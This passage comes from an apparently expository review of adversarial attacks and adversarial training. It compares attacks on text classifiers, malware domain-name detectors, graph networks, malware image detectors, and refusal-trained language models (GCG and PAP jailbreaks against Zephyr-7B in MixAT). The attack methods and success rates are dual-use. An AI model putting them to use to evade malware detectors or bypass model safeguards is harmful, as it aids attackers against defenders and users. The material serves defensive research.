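Charmer uses the Carlini-Wagner loss without its floor, so it can still rank texts that already fool the classifier. Its budget follows a 2020 re-evaluation of text attacks by Morris and colleagues, who recommend limiting character-level attacks by edit distance and word-level attacks by the similarity of the words and sentences.

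The next table compares Charmer with three word-level attacks on a BERT classifier of AG's News. The edit distances count characters.

| Attack | Success rate | Average edit distance | Similarity | Seconds per text |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GBDA | 42.1% | 17.8 | 0.93 | 13.9 |
| TextFooler | 79.0% | 53.2 | 0.84 | 3.8 |
| TextGrad | 85.9% | 55.4 | 0.77 | 8.0 |
| Charmer | 98.5% | 3.7 | 0.95 | 8.7 |

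Charmer succeeded most often and changed the least. Counting edits in characters favours it, because swapping a word can take five or ten character edits, but its lead in similarity does not depend on that count. A faster version, which took 3.1 seconds per text, still succeeded on 95.9% with 4.9 edits. TextGrad's success rate here is 11 points higher than the 74.5% its developers reported for BERT on AG's News, another sign that such figures depend on the model and settings.

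Charmer also works against general-purpose language models that are given the text to classify inside a prompt. Abad Rocamora and colleagues tested two such models, Llama 2 and Vicuna, and Charmer fooled each more than 95% of the time.

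## What hardened classifiers withstand

Adversarial training on symbolic inputs can alter the embeddings, the symbols themselves, or both. Drichel and colleagues give one argument for altering embeddings and one for altering symbols. A detector that withstood every change to its embeddings would also withstand every change to a domain name, because every name is a point in embedding space. But almost all points in that space match no name, so training on altered embeddings may waste the detector's capacity on learning to classify them.

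### Three ways to train the domain-name detector

Drichel and colleagues tried all three on the detector that most of their 32 attacks had fooled nearly every time.

For training on embeddings, they filled each batch with equal numbers of examples from the five embedding-space attacks. They drew a new perturbation budget at random for each batch, because earlier work on images had found that training against one budget gives less protection at others. They also drew Carlini-Wagner's confidence κ at random from 0 to 100, but set it to 0 half the time because the attack stopped succeeding at high values as the detector hardened.

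Training on names used finished names from all 32 attacks. HotFlip and MaskDGA each supplied a seventh of the attacked names, with HotFlip making between one and ten flips. The other 30 attacks shared the rest, so some supplied only six names in a batch of 256. Joint training alternated at random between the two kinds of batch.

The table shows false-negative rates for the first of the five detectors. "Embeddings only" means that the attack's output was not rounded, so an attacker could not use it.

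| Attack | Trained on names | Trained on embeddings | Trained on both |
|---|---|---|---|
| PGD, L2 budget, embeddings only | 96% | 23% | 100% |
| PGD, L2 budget, brute force, L2 rounding | 94% | 88% | 59% |
| PGD, L2 budget, cutoff, L2 rounding | 61% | 31% | 29% |
| PGD, L-infinity budget, brute force, cosine rounding | 96% | 98% | 94% |
| PGD, L-infinity budget, cutoff, cosine rounding | 56% | 71% | 66% |
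| AutoAttack, L2 budget, brute force, cosine rounding | 86% | 82% | 95% |
| AutoAttack, L2 budget, cutoff, cosine rounding | 44% | 36% | 72% |
| Carlini-Wagner, embeddings only | 100% | 82% | 100% |
| Carlini-Wagner, brute force, L2 rounding | 25% | 96% | 25% |
| Carlini-Wagner, brute force, cosine rounding | 32% | 81% | 34% |
| Carlini-Wagner, cutoff, cosine rounding | 11% | 33% | 13% |
| MaskDGA | 66% | 98% | 77% |

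HotFlip fooled the detector trained on names 99% of the time and the jointly trained detector 96% of the time. Averaged over all 32 attacks, the false-negative rate was about 62% after training on embeddings, 56% after training on names and 52% after training on both. Joint training was the best on average by a small margin, but it was the worst against AutoAttack with cosine rounding.

Training on names reduced the success rate of Carlini-Wagner with brute force from 89–98%, depending on the rounding distance, to at most 32%, while training on embeddings hardly helped. Length probably explains the difference. On the undefended detector, much of Carlini-Wagner's success under brute force came from making names longer. Training on finished names, unlike training on embeddings, includes long malicious names, so the detector can learn that length is not a sign of a harmless name. The results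 for PGD and AutoAttack fit this explanation, because training on embeddings protected better than training on names in nearly every case under the cutoff rule, which does not search over lengths.

Under the cutoff rule, training on embeddings raised Carlini-Wagner's success rate with cosine rounding from 12% to 33%. The attack searches for the smallest change that works. If small changes no longer work, it has to move the embeddings further, and a longer move is more likely to survive rounding. After joint training, Carlini-Wagner again fooled the detector on all the embeddings, presumably with small changes, and rounding again erased most of them.

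### Attacks left out of training

For their held-out attack tests, Drichel and colleagues repeated the joint training with one attack left out each time. These are again results for the first detector:

| Attack | Included in training | Left out |
|---|---|---|
| HotFlip | 96% | 99% |
| MaskDGA | 77% | 92% |
| PGD, L2 budget, brute force, L2 rounding | 59% | 77% |
| PGD, L2 budget, brute force, cosine rounding | 79% | 90% |
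| PGD, L-infinity budget, brute force, cosine rounding | 94% | 96% |
| AutoAttack, L2 budget, brute force, cosine rounding | 95% | 94% |
| Carlini-Wagner, brute force, cosine rounding | 34% | 33% |

Leaving Carlini-Wagner out of training made no real difference to the detector's resistance to it, so that resistance must come from training on the other attacks. Leaving out HotFlip or L-infinity PGD also changed little, but that is because training on them had hardly helped.

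Most of these tests are easier than a truly new attack would be, because each omitted attack closely resembles some of the others. AutoAttack contains two versions of PGD, and all five embedding-space attacks use the same six rounding methods. Leaving out a rounding method can matter more. When the training data omitted brute force and cosine rounding, Carlini-Wagner's success with that method rose from 34% to 97% on the first detector, although the other four detectors showed no rise that large.

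Drichel and colleagues also tested the detectors on names that other researchers had generated with four attacks. None of the detectors had been trained on these names. Joint training reduced the success rate of MaskDGA names from 78% to 48% and that of DeepDGA names from 25% to 18%, but made no difference to DeceptionDGA, at 74%, or KhaosDGA, at about 80%. DeepDGA and KhaosDGA each use a generative network, while DeceptionDGA was designed by hand to defeat a detector based on features such as name length. Training on 32 gradient-based attacks evidently gives little protection against names generated by unrelated methods.

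### Differences between the five detectors

Joint training left the first two detectors vulnerable to AutoAttack and to attacks on the embeddings, while the other three resisted both much better. Drichel and colleagues think that training settled into two different local optima, meaning solutions that no small change to the weights improves. They advise developers to attack a classifier again after hardening it, and suggest that adjusting the balance between the two kinds of batch might give more consistent results.

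The first detector seems to have reached the better solution when trained without L-infinity PGD. The success rate of AutoAttack with an L2 budget, brute force and cosine rounding then fell from 95% to 42%. But in this run the two most successful attacks, L-infinity PGD with the same rounding and HotFlip, still succeeded on 96% and 98% of names respectively.

### When an attack fails on embeddings but succeeds on names

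L-infinity PGD fooled the detector trained on embeddings for only 5% of names before rounding but for 98% after cosine rounding with brute force, which looks contradictory. If the embeddings of the rounded names lay within PGD's budget, then for at least 93% of names PGD missed a point that would have fooled the detector. Drichel and colleagues do not discuss this gap, so the explanation has to be inferred from their figures.

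The paper does not say which L-infinity budget produced the 5%. The largest was 1, which the paper treats as no limit. On the undefended detector, names from this attack differed from the originals by an average of 0.70 in the coordinate that changed most, so most of them probably fit within a budget of 1. The hardened detector has different embeddings, so this may not hold there. If the 5% came from a small budget, PGD may have been unable to reach the names at all.

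PGD's low success rates seem to come at least partly from a poor search, and the evidence for this from the other attacks doesn't depend on rounding. AutoAttack, tested over the same range of L-infinity budgets, fooled the same detector on 71% of the embeddings. If this rate and PGD's come from the same budget, PGD missed a point that fools the detector for at least 66% of names. With L2 budgets, PGD succeeded on 23% and AutoAttack on 72%.

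Brute force gives the attacker 57 names to choose from, but this cannot explain the whole gap. The cutoff rule produces only one name, and PGD with cosine rounding still succeeded 71% of the time.

A change to the toy detector shows how a failed vector can round to a successful name. As before, u is the first coordinate of a letter's embedding, which is 0 for a and 1 for b. Let the score be

0.4 − Σ u + 2 Σ sin²(πu), summed over the letters.

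The new term is zero at u = 0 and u = 1, so every name keeps its old score, but it raises the score between the letters. Suppose PGD starts at "aa" and takes one large step to u = 0.6 for both letters, the limit of its L-infinity budget. The score there is about 2.8, so the detector flags the embeddings. The embeddings round to "bb", which scores −1.6 and passes. In this case PGD could not have found "bb" itself, because "bb" lies outside the budget.

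With a larger budget but very small steps, PGD fails for another reason. It stops at u ≈ 0.025 for both letters, where the score is about 0.37 and any further small step worsens the score. But the new term has zero slope at the letters themselves, so HotFlip estimates the same gain as before, changes one letter and succeeds.

Training on embeddings could produce a similar shape if the detector learns to treat vectors between symbols as a sign of an attack, because rounding removes that sign. This would be a form of gradient masking, in which a defence makes gradients less useful for finding successful attacks without removing those attacks. In their review of earlier work, Drichel and colleagues mention two remedies, restarting the attack from many random points and trying examples made for the unhardened model. One could also start PGD at the rounded names and see whether it stays there.

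The same reversal occurred when joint training excluded L-infinity PGD. On the embeddings, PGD succeeded on 3% of names and AutoAttack with an L-infinity budget on 87%. After cosine rounding with brute force, PGD succeeded on 96% and AutoAttack on 45%. An evaluator who tested only the embeddings would have wrongly ranked AutoAttack above PGD for an attacker who needs real names.

### Biases in the training data

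The attacks also revealed shortcuts that the detector had learned from its training data. Drichel and colleagues compared the successful adversarial names with ordinary names and found that the hyphen was the most common character in the adversarial ones. Hyphens are fairly common in the harmless names from the university network but almost absent from the malicious names in DGArchive. Many of the successful adversarial names were also longer than 40 characters, although hardly any name in either source is longer than 35.

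To confirm that these were real weaknesses, they wrote two attacks that use no gradients. HyphenDGA replaces about half the characters, chosen at random, with hyphens. LengthDGA adds copies of the letter "i" to the front of a name until it has 48 characters. The table gives the average false-negative rates over all five detectors.

| Attack | Undefended | Joint training |
|---|---|---|
| HyphenDGA | 99.9% | 40.0% |
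| LengthDGA | 96.0% | 2.4% |

The training included neither attack. The 2.4% is lower than the share of unaltered names the undefended detector misses, probably around 10%, so lengthening a name may now make it easier to detect. This supports the explanation for Carlini-Wagner's decline under brute force. The hyphen bias is only partly gone, since an operator with no access to the detector could still get 40% of names past it with a trivial edit.

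Drichel and Meyer had earlier removed several biases from this type of detector by examining what its predictions depended on, but that method had missed both of these. Drichel and colleagues recommend using adversarial training alongside this analysis. After joint training, they looked for new patterns of the same kind and found none.

### Whether the remaining successes are mistakes

Drichel and colleagues argue that the high rates for HotFlip and L-infinity PGD are less worrying than they look. An attacker who has the weights and can change a name without limit will eventually produce names distributed like real harmless ones, which a detector should classify as benign. As evidence, they report that the names that fooled the hardened detector had become similar to harmless names in length and characters.

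This reply is reasonable for PGD with brute force, which replaced almost the whole name in the tests on the undefended detector. It is less convincing for HotFlip, because one or two flips were enough before hardening, and a pseudo-random name with two changed characters is still mostly pseudo-random. Drichel and colleagues give a single HotFlip rate for each hardened detector, with no breakdown by number of flips. If HotFlip needed ten flips instead of one after hardening, the 96% rate would not show that improvement.

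They also point out that a real system would combine the results for the many names that an infected computer looks up. But at a false-negative rate of 96%, the detector flags only 4 in 100 malicious names. Combining results helps only if the detector flags a much smaller share of harmless names, and adjusting it to raise fewer false alarms would also make it catch fewer malicious names.

Adding a second detector that reads full domain names does not prevent evasion either. Drichel and colleagues adapted their attacks to the combined model and could reliably get past it.

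### Accuracy on real traffic

Adversarial training often makes a classifier worse on ordinary inputs. To check for this, Drichel and colleagues tested the detectors on 373 million harmless failed lookups recorded on Siemens's company network in April 2019, and on about 1.2 million malicious names that 46 domain generation algorithms produced that month. The training data came from a different network and ended 17 months earlier.

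With the detectors set to flag 0.1% of harmless names, the undefended ones caught 69.0% of malicious names on average and the hardened ones 73.3%. With 1% false alarms, the rates were 89.5% and 91.5%. Hardening did not help with names from an algorithm called Nymaim2, which remained very hard to detect. On a network of this size, even a 0.1% rate produces about 373,000 false alarms in a month, which is another reason to combine the results for many names.

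The hardened detectors were also better at recognising 27 algorithms that appeared after the training data ended, detecting 80.5% of their names on average, compared with 75.8% without hardening. About half of that gain comes from one algorithm, Enviserv, for which detection rose from 33% to nearly 100%. Hardening improved detection for 21 of the 27, but for most of them the gain was small.

### HotFlip training on news texts

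Ebrahimi and colleagues had compared training on embeddings and on symbols six years earlier, using their character-based news classifier. For HotFlip training, they changed 20% of the characters in each training text, choosing all the flips from a single gradient to save time. For embedding training, they adapted the method of Miyato and colleagues, which adds a little noise in the direction that raises the loss. They also trained a classifier on random character changes, then attacked every classifier with HotFlip, using beam search and flips only.

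| Training | Error on unaltered texts | HotFlip's success rate |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 8.27% | 98.16% |
| Random character changes | 8.60% | 95.63% |
| Noise on embeddings | 8.03% | 87.43% |
| HotFlip | 7.65% | 69.32% |

HotFlip training gave the most protection and the lowest error on unaltered texts. Ebrahimi and colleagues still considered the attack's remaining success rate unacceptable, and attributed it mainly to the difference between the quick attack used in training and the stronger beam search used in the test.

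The comparison favours HotFlip training, because the test used the same kind of attack. The test included no held-out attack, so we can't tell which classifier would have done best against a new one. Embedding noise reduced HotFlip's success by 10.7 points, even though the classifier never saw an altered text during training. That was four times the reduction from training on random changes to real characters. Choosing the change by gradient seems to have mattered more than producing valid symbols.

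HotFlip training worked far better here than on domain names, where HotFlip still had a success rate of at least 96%. One possible reason is that only a seventh of the attacked names in Drichel and colleagues' training came from HotFlip. Another is that a news item contains many clues to its topic, most of which survive a few typos. People labelled the altered items almost as accurately as the originals, so a classifier could in principle learn to do the same. A short pseudo-random name contains far fewer clues and may be impossible to classify correctly after a few well-chosen edits.

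### Training budgets on graphs

Protection can also disappear when the attacker makes more changes than the developer expected. Xu and colleagues trained their graph network against PGD on the edges, limited to 5% of the edges in the original graph. The share of documents it misclassified under a 5% attack fell from 28.0% to 22.0% on Cora and from 36.0% to 32.2% on Citeseer, and its accuracy on the unaltered graph stayed about the same. They then varied the training and attack budgets separately. These are the error rates on Cora:

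| Training | No attack | Attack on 5% of edges | Attack on 10% | Attack on 15% | Attack on 20% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No hardening | 18.1% | 27.9% | 32.7% | 36.7% | 40.2% |
| Trained at 5% | 18.2% | 22.0% | 32.1% | 36.2% | 40.1% |
| Trained at 10% | 19.0% | 23.9% | 26.4% | 33.4% | 36.3% |
| Trained at 15% | 20.2% | 24.8% | 27.7% | 29.7% | 36.3% |
| Trained at 20% | 21.3% | 26.5% | 31.0% | 32.9% | 33.5% |

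Training at 5% helps against an attack of that size but is almost useless against one twice as large. Training at 20% protects against large attacks but loses most of the benefit against small ones and raises error by three points when there is no attack. Xu and colleagues recommend 10% as a compromise.

Gosch, Geisler and colleagues (2023), in *Adversarial Training for Graph Neural Networks*, however, attribute most of this protection to self-training, another part of the procedure, rather than to training on attacks. In self-training, an ordinary network first uses the unaltered graph to predict labels for all the unlabelled documents, including the test documents. The hardened network then trains on those predictions, so it has already learned an answer for each test document before the attacker changes any edges.

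To separate the effects of self-training and adversarial training, Gosch and colleagues trained networks with each method alone, both or neither. Self-training alone provided most of the robustness. Adversarial training added only a little, and without self-training it could make the network less robust. They also trained a more flexible network with both methods, using a very strong attack. Its accuracy stayed almost constant under severe attacks because it had learned to match each document's words to the predicted label and ignore the edges.

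A fairer test uses documents that were absent during training. On such documents, Gosch and colleagues found that adversarial training does help if the network can adjust how much it relies on neighbours at different distances. Under attack, accuracy fell about a quarter as much as it did with ordinary training.

They also question the budgets. On Cora ML, 5% of the edges is 798 changes, while the average document has fewer than six links. An attacker can therefore replace all the links of many documents, which may remove any good reason to expect the original label. This resembles Drichel and colleagues' point about unlimited changes to a domain name. Gosch and colleagues therefore limit the number of changes around each document as well as the total.

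Defences that redesign the network instead of training it on attacks have similar trouble with large budgets. Hou, Feng and colleagues (2023), in *Robust Graph Neural Networks via Unbiased Aggregation*, ran PGD directly against many such defences on Cora ML. Before any attack, an ordinary graph network was 85.0% accurate, and a network that ignores the edges, which no edge attack can affect, was 65.0% accurate. When the attacker could change 20% of the edges, the ordinary network fell to 60.9% and several of the defended ones were also below 65.0%. At 40%, the ordinary network fell to 48.4%, and the best defence, their own, reached 65.1%, almost no better than ignoring the edges.

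### Changes to features and changes to programs

*Can Drift-Adaptive Malware Detectors Be Made Robust?* (Li, Akil and Bertino, 2026) shows an even sharper separation between attacks. Li, Akil and Bertino hardened a detector that converts Windows programs to images and is retrained each month as malware changes. They trained one set of detectors on PGD, which alters the pixels slightly, whether or not any program would produce the resulting image. They trained another set on MalGuise, a black-box attack that modifies the program itself. MalGuise redirects some of the program's function calls through added code that contains instructions with no effect, so the program still works.

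The table shows attack success rates, averaged over five monthly updates and three false-alarm settings. The last column is the share of unaltered malware that the detector catches.

| Training | PGD, budget 8/255 | MalGuise | Malware caught |
|---|---|---|---|
| No hardening | 100% | 12.9% | 70.3% |
| PGD, budget 2/255 | 75.9% | 13.8% | 66.6% |
| PGD, budget 8/255 | 12.1% | 10.2% | 57.5% |
| MalGuise, recent malware only | 100% | 5.1% | 70.0% |
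| MalGuise, older and recent malware | 100% | 3.2% | 31.3% |

Training a detector on either PGD or MalGuise did not consistently protect it against the other attack. Li and colleagues attribute this to PGD making small changes across the whole image, while MalGuise makes larger changes in a few places. Protection also depended on the perturbation budget, as PGD attacks on a detector trained at 2/255 succeeded 3.2% of the time at that budget but 75.9% of the time at 8/255.

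The test does not isolate the difference between vectors and symbols, because PGD had access to the weights and MalGuise could only query the detector. MalGuise was also a weak attack on this detector without hardening, which leaves little room to measure an improvement. The 100% for PGD does not mean that all the malware could evade detection, since nobody turned the altered images back into programs.

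Training only on vectors, using PGD at the larger budget, cut the share of malware caught by 13 percentage points and barely changed the success rate of an attack that produces working programs. Training on real altered programs from recent months reduced detection very little. Adding older altered programs made training take 77 times as long as ordinary training and caused the detector to miss more than two thirds of unaltered malware.

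### Why the studies disagree about vectors and symbols

Ebrahimi and colleagues found that training on symbols works better than training on embeddings. Drichel and colleagues found that it depends on the attack, and Li and colleagues found that neither kind of training carries over to the other kind of attack. Much of the disagreement comes from which attacks each study tested. In each study, a classifier tends to do best against attacks that resemble its training data, and Ebrahimi and colleagues tested only HotFlip. The embedding training also differed, with one study using small noise and another using five strong attacks with budgets up to the largest possible.

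*MixAT* (2025) compares a wider range of attacks on language models trained to refuse harmful requests. These models generate text instead of choosing a class, so the attack success rates do not carry over to classifiers, but the attacker has the same choice between altering vectors and altering symbols. The table gives results for one model, Zephyr-7B. GCG, which descends from HotFlip, swaps tokens in a string added to the request. PAP rewrites the request in persuasive language. The last column gives the share of requests for which at least one tested attack succeeded.

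| Training | GCG | PAP | Any attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| No hardening | 85.0% | 87.5% | 100% |
| Embeddings | 12.5% | 25.0% | 67.5% |
| GCG strings | 0% | 65.0% | 77.5% |
| PAP rewrites | 55.0% | 2.5% | 77.5% |
| Embeddings and PAP rewrites, alternating | 10.0% | 2.5% | 22.5% |
| Embeddings of PAP rewrites | 12.5% | 0% | 15.0% |

Training on one kind of real text almost eliminated the corresponding attack but left the model vulnerable to the other. Training on embeddings gave moderate protection against both. The rates differ in steps of 2.5 points, which suggests that each was measured on only 40 requests, so small differences mean little. But the gap between a single kind of training (67.5% or more) and the combinations (22.5% or less) is too large to be chance.

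The last two rows combine vectors and symbols differently. In joint training, Drichel and colleagues alternated between vectors and symbols. MixAT, in the last row, rewrites the request and then perturbs the embeddings of the rewritten version, so the model trains on points around real attacks as well as around the original requests. For domain names, the equivalent would be perturbing the embeddings of names that HotFlip or rounded PGD had already altered. Drichel and colleagues did not try this, and it would be a natural next test for a detector that HotFlip still fools 96% of the time.
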